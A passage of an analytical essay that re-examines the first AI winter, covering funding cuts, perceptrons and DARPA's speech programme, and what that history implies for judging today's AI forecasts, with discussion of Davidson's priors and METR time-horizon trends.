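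ARPA's director told Congress that he and his deputy had already reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968 to steer the agency towards military needs, so the turn towards applications began before the amendment. The amendment added a requirement to justify each project in writing. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the computing office from 1969 to 1973, remembered "considerable paperwork" and having to take on more development work to defend the overall mix. His staff emphasized possible impact over theory in the AI submissions to Congress. Roland adds that the Defense Department kept its stricter habits after Congress loosened the law.

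The amendment's main effect on AI was probably indirect. It made researchers and their sponsors promise military benefits from work that was still exploratory, which tends to encourage more of the exaggeration that Moravec described.

### Translation, perceptrons and speech

Machine translation lost its funding first. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee chaired by John Pierce and sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, reported that machines translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people did. The government had spent about $20 million on machine translation, and most American funding for it stopped after the report. Poor results did end this research programme, but that was eight years before the usual starting date of the AI winter, and ARPA continued to fund other kinds of AI generously.

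The next setback was in neural networks. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt had developed the perceptron, a simple network of artificial neurons, at a Navy-funded university laboratory. A basic perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. It learns by adjusting the weights. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with only one layer of adjustable weights have severe limits.

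The simplest example is a network that should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Its weights are *a* and *b*, and its threshold is *t*.

- When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the output should be 0, so *t* cannot be negative.
- When only the first input is 1, the output should be 1, so *a* must be greater than *t*.
- When only the second input is 1, the output should again be 1, so *b* must be greater than *t*.

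So *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, and therefore greater than *t*. The perceptron will output 1 when both inputs are 1, which is wrong, and no choice of weights can fix it. An extra layer of neurons solves the problem, but researchers at the time had no good method for training one.

Money for neural networks was scarce until the mid-1980s, partly because of Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that Elaine Rich dismissed the whole approach in two sentences of her 1983 textbook. Neural network researchers went through a long winter, but AI as a whole did not collapse, because the rival symbolic tradition kept its funding. Minsky worked in that tradition and led one of ARPA's favourite laboratories.

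The speech programme is the best test of whether the symbolic laboratories lost funding because of poor results. Roberts started Speech Understanding Research in 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee that Pierce also chaired. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, persuaded him to aim for 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. He committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to continue for another five.

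At the end of the five years, Carnegie demonstrated two systems, Harpy and Hearsay, and the contractor Bolt, Beranek and Newman demonstrated a third. SRI and the System Development Corporation had built a fourth together, but nobody tested it. Harpy came closest to the targets, and the National Research Council thinks it may have exceeded them. It did well largely because its makers had built in a lot of information about which sentences a speaker might say. The targets allowed this because they specified a restricted subject, but it made the method hard to extend to freer speech.

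Nobody had settled the details of the tests at the start, so people disagreed about whether Harpy had passed. Some DARPA managers thought the programme had failed. Licklider thought it had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device".

Some popular accounts probably garble what happened when they say that DARPA cancelled a $3 million-a-year speech contract at Carnegie in 1974. The $3 million was the yearly budget of the whole programme, which Carnegie shared with several other groups, and the final demonstrations took place in 1976. Roland writes that George Heilmeier cut speech funding drastically because the work had missed its benchmarks, but Heilmeier did not become DARPA's director until 1975. The National Research Council's account, that DARPA let the five years run and then refused to fund the next five, fits these dates better.

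So a programme that arguably met its written targets still lost its funding, because some of the people paying for it had hoped for more. They were right that a practical product was a long way off. James and Janet Baker, who had developed a statistical approach at Carnegie, moved to IBM in 1975 and built a 1,000-word system that took about an hour to decode one sentence. But the approach was sound, and by 1997 the Bakers' company was selling a 23,000-word dictation program. DARPA resumed large-scale speech research in 1984, and this time its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance.

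### Heilmeier's questions, and the missing budgets

Heilmeier was an engineer from the electronics company RCA who had spent several years at the Pentagon before he took over DARPA. He asked the same six questions about every proposal, including what was new about it, how to measure success and what the intermediate milestones were. He mocked the agency as "NSF West", meaning that it behaved like a second National Science Foundation. By his own account, a delegation of AI researchers told him that his job was to "get the money to the good people and don't ask any questions". He called this irresponsible and said the researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon".

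The story makes Heilmeier look good, but it is consistent with what Newell said about the 1960s. It also explains the role of the broken promises more convincingly than Moravec's account does. Heilmeier demanded practical applications from all of DARPA's programmes. Robert Kahn, whose research on computer networks was already useful to the armed forces, easily satisfied him. Many AI researchers could not, even after more than a decade of support. Their record did not cause the policy, but it left them badly placed to meet it. Heilmeier still funded AI that he thought would be useful. For example, he promoted a simulated Navy command centre and computers designed to run McCarthy's programming language, LISP.

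According to Roland, the computing office as a whole spent about 60% of its money on basic research and 40% on applied research at the start of the 1970s. In the second half of the decade those proportions were roughly reversed, and Heilmeier held the total flat from 1975 to 1977. If a flat budget goes from 60% basic research to 40%, basic research loses a third of its money. Consumer prices also rose by about 13% in those two years, which would bring the loss to roughly 40% in real terms. This is only an illustration, because the shift began before Heilmeier arrived and the figures include networking and other subjects. Funding also tightened beyond computing. Heilmeier's successor, Robert Fossum, told Congress that DARPA's whole budget had fallen steadily in constant dollars from 1970 to 1976.

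For AI itself, the available figures are scattered and measure different things:

| Period | What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | AI work within Project MAC, per year | About $0.8 million | National Research Council |
| 1971–76 | The speech programme, per year | $3 million | National Research Council |
| 1982 | DARPA's whole computing office | $82 million | Roland |
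| 1984 | All federal AI research | $105.6 million | National Research Council |

The National Research Council's yearly totals for AI spending begin in 1984, so they cannot show whether DARPA's total fell in the 1970s, or by how much.

The clearest cuts were in robotics. When ARPA's money for SRI's robot project ran out, Peter Hart, one of its researchers, moved into expert systems and became known for PROSPECTOR, a program for geologists. The National Research Council links the decline in robotics to the American Study Group, a panel the Defense Department supposedly set up in response to the Lighthill report. According to this account, the panel included leading AI researchers, raised some of Lighthill's questions and influenced Heilmeier's thinking. But the National Research Council relies on a 1982 work by James Fleck and cites no document from the panel itself, so the evidence for what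 the panel reportedly concluded is weak. The AI researcher Saul Amarel denied that the Lighthill report had any effect in the United States, and DARPA had enough reasons of its own to cut robotics.

### Was there a general collapse?

There was probably no general collapse in the United States. Thomas Haigh argued this in 2023 in Communications of the ACM, using membership figures for SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society. SIGART grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, or about 23% a year. That was slightly faster than in the previous four years, when membership roughly doubled. The society as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Nearly a thousand people registered for the international AI conference in 1977.

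Haigh also looked at how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in books. Its use rose steadily through the 1970s, then fell sharply after the late 1980s, when the market for expert systems collapsed in what Haigh considers the real AI winter. By 2010 the phrase was less than a third as common as at its peak. A similar slump in the 1970s would probably have shown up in the data too, although books appear some time after the events they discuss, and critics of AI also use the phrase.

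The membership figures are weaker evidence about money. People could join SIGART without having a research grant, and its bulletin counted people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them as part of the AI community. SIGART also had far more computer science students to recruit, as American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 1970–71 and 15,121 in 1980–81, an increase of about 20% a year. A growing field can still be short of money. If funding had stayed level while the number of researchers grew as fast as SIGART's membership, funding per researcher would have fallen by nearly two-thirds in five years, which many people would have called a winter. Membership of an American society also reveals little about Britain, where Edinburgh did suffer cuts.

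In *Boomtimes*, Nilsson (2013), who worked on Shakey at SRI, accepts that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report caused difficulties for basic research. But he writes that the promise of applications sustained overall funding from government and industry, and he calls the decade from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". In *Conferences, Books, and Funding*, Nilsson (2013) writes that support for basic research in the preceding period grew "and then waned a bit". His testimony is valuable because his own laboratory lost its robot funding, which gave him more reason than most to remember a disaster. However, his boom includes the early 1980s, when expert systems attracted heavy funding, and those good years could hide some poor ones at the start of the boom.

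Nilsson's account fits the rest of the evidence reasonably well. The big laboratories kept most of their money but had less freedom in spending it, and applied work grew at the expense of basic research. Roland's heading for these years is "AI Autumn", which seems about right for DARPA.

The idea of a winter probably caught on because the people who felt the change most were also influential. Six of the nine invited papers at the 1977 conference came from Simon, Minsky, McCarthy, two of Simon's former students and a student of one of those students. By Haigh's count, the seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977 had eight authors, all with degrees from MIT or Stanford. He points out that the researchers and graduates of these laboratories were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. Unlike most new members of SIGART, they had experienced a time when funding came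 without scrutiny.

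## How is the episode used to judge AI forecasts today?

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, treats the first AI winter as one turn of a cycle. An apparent breakthrough leads researchers to predict rapid progress, governments and companies fund the work, and they withdraw the money when progress stalls. She expected the cycle to continue. She also repeats the story that critical reports led to sharp funding cuts in both Britain and the United States. That is doubtful for the United States, but her argument depends more on the missed forecasts than on the budgets.

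One of the forecasts she quotes shows that Claude Shannon was less cautious than his reputation suggests. In 1961 he told a panel how hard judgement and insight were proving, but that same year he also said he "confidently" expected something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame" within ten or fifteen years.

Mitchell also tries to explain why researchers keep making the same mistake, since past failures alone do not show that the next forecast is wrong. She describes four fallacies. Researchers treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence, which the engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. They assume that whatever people find hard is hard for machines, although chess proved easier to automate than walking down a crowded pavement. They mislead themselves by describing programs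 with words such as "understand". They also suppose that intelligence is possible without a body.

The founders' faith in chess is a clear case of the first fallacy. But two of Mitchell's own examples have dated quickly. She named self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as long-promised technologies that had proved much harder than many people expected. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following year, and *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes self-driving cars as safer than human drivers. Mitchell was right that both technologies were late, but their lateness was a poor predictor of how much longer they would take.

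Some current sceptics draw a different lesson. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Emily Bender (2026), a linguist at the University of Washington, also attributes the winters to researchers who promised too much. However, her main claim is that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. If she is right, changing the dates in the founders' forecasts would not have fixed them.

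Others count the misses. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, begins with Simon and Newell and includes the 1970 quotation that Minsky denied, but its entry doesn't mention the denial. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest predictions. By August 2026, five had come due and only one, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true.

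Neither list can show how often experts are wrong, because loud predictions are unusual and an archive of errors leaves out the successes. Also, until human-level AI exists, every forecast of its arrival that comes due will be wrong, however good the forecasters are. Suppose it arrives in 2035, and forecasters' guesses have always been split evenly between earlier and later dates. In 2026, every guess that had come due would be wrong, and nobody could yet see that half of all the guesses were too late. The archive would look much as it does now, even though the forecasters were unbiased.

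### A thin record

In 2016, Muehlhauser tested an inference like Mitchell's, that repeated hype in the past should make people discount current forecasts. Open Philanthropy was looking into the risks of advanced AI, and he had encountered this view. He concluded that the early hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerated it. After about 1973, few experts seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the founders' failure. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems that companies could sell.

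If that is right, there were two cycles of funding and enthusiasm but only one clear episode in which leading researchers predicted human-level AI and were badly wrong, which is weak evidence of a pattern. Unlike the founders, some researchers in the 1980s warned publicly about a coming winter while funding was still coming in.

Muehlhauser also examined a collection of 65 individual forecasts often used to study the field's record. Only five came from the earliest AI scientists, all before 1971. Another 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. (Muehlhauser puts the remainder at 29, which must be a slip for 19 if the total is 65.) Only three dated from between 1971 and 1992. Contractors working with MIRI, an AI safety organization, had compiled the collection, and most of Kruel's interviews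 appeared on a website that MIRI had created. Muehlhauser thought a search by people in other circles might have found quite different forecasts.

Even a larger collection might not have helped much. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in old forecasts on many subjects and found few, because the wording was often too vague to score and forecasters rarely said how confident they were. The AI founders had the same habits. Simon wrote only that machines "will be capable" of doing any work by 1980, without giving a probability. If he thought in 1960 that the chance was 60%, his miss was unremarkable, but if he was 99% certain, he was badly overconfident.

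Muehlhauser's employer had an interest in taking AI seriously, but his figures are easy to check, and a thin record doesn't support today's optimists either.

The founders' record is awkward for people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend, because many of them also think human-level AI may be near. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 essay on AI as a global risk that the field's broken promises showed less about how hard AI is than about how easily people believe they understand it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the pioneers had underestimated the technical difficulties, which leaves open how great those difficulties are and how much work remains. Both points are sound, but Yudkowsky's also applies to anyone who feels sure that human-level AI is close.

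More recently, some writers have reversed Mitchell's inference. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Dylan Matthews, who now works for the funder that employed Muehlhauser, recalls dismissing worries about AI as a journalist in 2015. He says he was wrong and now trusts the people who took AI seriously much more. His argument has some force, since those people staked their careers on the idea before there was much evidence for it. But Matthews is choosing his forecasters after learning how things turned out. He admits that similar speculation went badly wrong among the Extropians, whose mailing list was a meeting place for the 1990s futurists in Muehlhauser's collection.

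### How much should seventy failed years count?

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson worked out how much the long wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI) should lower one's expectations. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard once a year how much effort was going into AI research and that nobody had yet built AGI.

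In the simplest version, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. A forecaster starts by giving the first year a chance of 1/*X* and lowers the estimate after each failure. After *n* failures, the chance for the next year is 1/(*X* + *n*). Call the bottom of that fraction *N*. The chance that the next year fails is (*N* − 1)/*N*, the chance that the following one then fails too is *N*/(*N* + 1), and so on. Multiplying *m* of these fractions together cancels everything except the first top and the last bottom, which leaves (*N* − 1)/(*N* + *m* − 1). So the chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is

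*m* / (*N* + *m* − 1).

The table applies this to periods of twenty years.

| First-year chance in 1956 | Success within 20 years, as seen in 1956 | As seen in 1974, after 18 failures | As seen in 2026, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 95% | 51% | 22% |
| 1/20 | 51% | 35% | 18% |
| 1/300 | 6.3% | 5.9% | 5.1% |

A first-year chance of 1/2 comes from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for events we know nothing about. Davidson considers it implausibly high for AGI. The middle row fits a founder who thought AGI had about an even chance of arriving within twenty years. The bottom row uses Davidson's central value. The failures hardly matter in that row, because someone who expected to wait centuries learns little from the first seventy years.

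The failures are more useful for deciding whom to believe. Suppose that in 1956 someone gave equal weight to the forecaster who said 1/2 and the one who said 1/300. The optimist had put the chance of eighteen straight failures at about 5%, and the cautious forecaster had put it at 94%. By 1974 the optimist's share of the weight should drop from 50% to about 5%. The combined forecast for the next twenty years falls from 51% to 8%. Another 52 years of failure only lower it to 5.4%, so in this example most of the change due to the absence of AGI had happened by the time the winter began.

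Davidson's full model also counts trials by the growth in researchers and computing power. Both have grown quickly, so each recent year contains more trials, which raises the estimates. His central estimate in 2021 was an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, with plausible settings giving 1% to 18%. He concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. Within his model, anyone who put the chance below about 5% must have expected, before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

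The forecast depends mostly on the first-year chance, which is largely guesswork. A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the method, objected that a "first trial" has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. Davidson defends the trials as a convenient way to spread belief over how much effort AGI will take, which doesn't require anyone to take them literally. He says other methods would give similar answers from the same assumptions. That answers the complaint about trials, but the forecaster still has to choose the first-year chance.

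The method also ignores all direct evidence of progress, so it gives the same answer however capable AI is in 2026. Davidson intended it only as a prior, a starting point to revise with other evidence. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved his own view strongly towards earlier dates because AI was already much better at AI research than he had realized and was improving faster.

### Forecasts from measured trends

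Much of the direct evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate changes with task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The time horizons of the best public models had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours.

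Forecasters can extend such a trend and soon find out whether they were right, whereas Simon had no such measurement to extend in 1957. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast for the end of 2026 with a median of 24 hours, a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The forecaster lost confidence in it when Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours early that year. The median turned out to be close, although the comparison is rough because METR had added longer tasks in the meantime.

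Unlike the field's founders, recent forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders expected it to be slightly faster. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

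The largest error was also about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although Todd notes that formal validation of OpenAI's solution could take several years. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another prize problem, followed in November with Claude's help. The median forecast was therefore about 28 years too late, whereas Simon and Newell's chess forecast was thirty years too early.

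Todd's scoring covers a short period and mostly concerns test scores and revenue. He notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The boldest forecasters also look less impressive than his title suggests. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, which described AI research becoming automated during 2027. They found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as they had described, and later raised that figure to 75%. Whether AI forecasters predicted progress that was too slow or too fast therefore depends on which ones a critic picks.

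It would be unfair to put a one-year forecast of a measured quantity in the same reference class as Minsky's "within a generation". But forecasters have extended trends before and failed. The three forecasts from 1971 to 1992 in Muehlhauser's collection all extrapolated computing power until it matched an estimate of the human brain's. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions quotes one of those forecasters, Hans Moravec, who was "confident" in 1988 that exponential growth would bring humanlike computers by around 2010. Computers did keep getting faster, but the assumption that enough speed would produce humanlike ability was weak.

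The weak step in today's AI forecasts is from benchmark tasks to real work. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried, though the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. The trend therefore seems reliable as a description of METR's tasks, but it is less certain that each doubling is an equal step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

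METR has begun testing work that is harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the organization asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. His ratios imply that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. He compares these with a benchmark figure of 26.7 hours, which was reconstructed from other test scores and is probably too high. Todd reports that METR's 80% horizon passed 3 hours in April, and he thought it was on track to reach 6 hours by the end of the year. Even 6 hours is about thirty times OpenAI's figure.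 Real tasks that nobody could finish could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

The most dramatic current forecast depends heavily on this step from benchmarks to real work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather keep its AI systems than employ the best human researchers without them. Before this update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They changed their minds after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI.

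That is far better evidence than a checkers program and a few proofs, but outsiders cannot examine much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to interpret much of it. The forecast for 2027 combines a measured trend with a judgement about what the trend means, and the founders' record is still a reason to be careful about that judgement.

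Kapoor and colleagues accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Their main argument, which would hold even if that gap closed, is that the speed of human and organizational change limits AI's effects on society more than capability does. For example, AI may find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and companies find safe ways to shorten them.

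This is a better objection to rapid social change than the winter is, because it does not require progress to stall. It is consistent with the lack of a large effect on employment and output so far. It is harder to reconcile with revenue, since customers have been buying AI faster than most forecasters expected. It is also little help in predicting how soon an AI company could automate its own research, where there are fewer outside institutions to slow the work.

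### Funding then and now

In *NLP Meets the World* (2025), Shomir Wilson uses the AI winters to advise natural language processing researchers on dealing with journalists. He argues that realistic claims do the field little harm compared with a sudden collapse in public interest. He recommends talking about successes that people no longer think of as AI research, such as spam filters and searchable old books, because they show how long useful products take to mature.

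The advice is sensible, but Wilson admits that one careful researcher is unlikely to change public opinion. The person who exaggerates gets the attention or the grant, and the whole field later suffers from the disappointment.

Wilson's warning is about money, which can disappear while a technology is working, as it did for DARPA's speech programme. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) describes about 200 technology booms that needed a lot of physical construction. Three in four ended in a bust, and share prices in the busts fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. British bicycle makers went through a bust in the 1890s, but people kept riding bicycles.

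A bust today would start differently from the funding cuts of the 1970s, when AI depended on a few public funders. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. Matthews expects spending on AI infrastructure to reach $650–700 billion this year, whereas all federal AI research in 1984 cost $105.6 million. The first figure is mostly for construction and the second is for research, but the difference is enormous even after adjusting for inflation.

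Having customers makes the field less dependent on a few officials, but debt adds a new danger because lenders must be repaid on a fixed schedule. Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. To cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64% a year, to almost 2.7 times its current level. Revenue could miss that target even if AI keeps improving, and a bust would then result from too much borrowing rather than a failure of capability.

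Such a bust would still affect forecasts, because less money would buy fewer chips and experiments, which in Davidson's model means fewer trials each year. Human-level AI would probably come later, but the bust would not be evidence that it was harder to build than people had thought.
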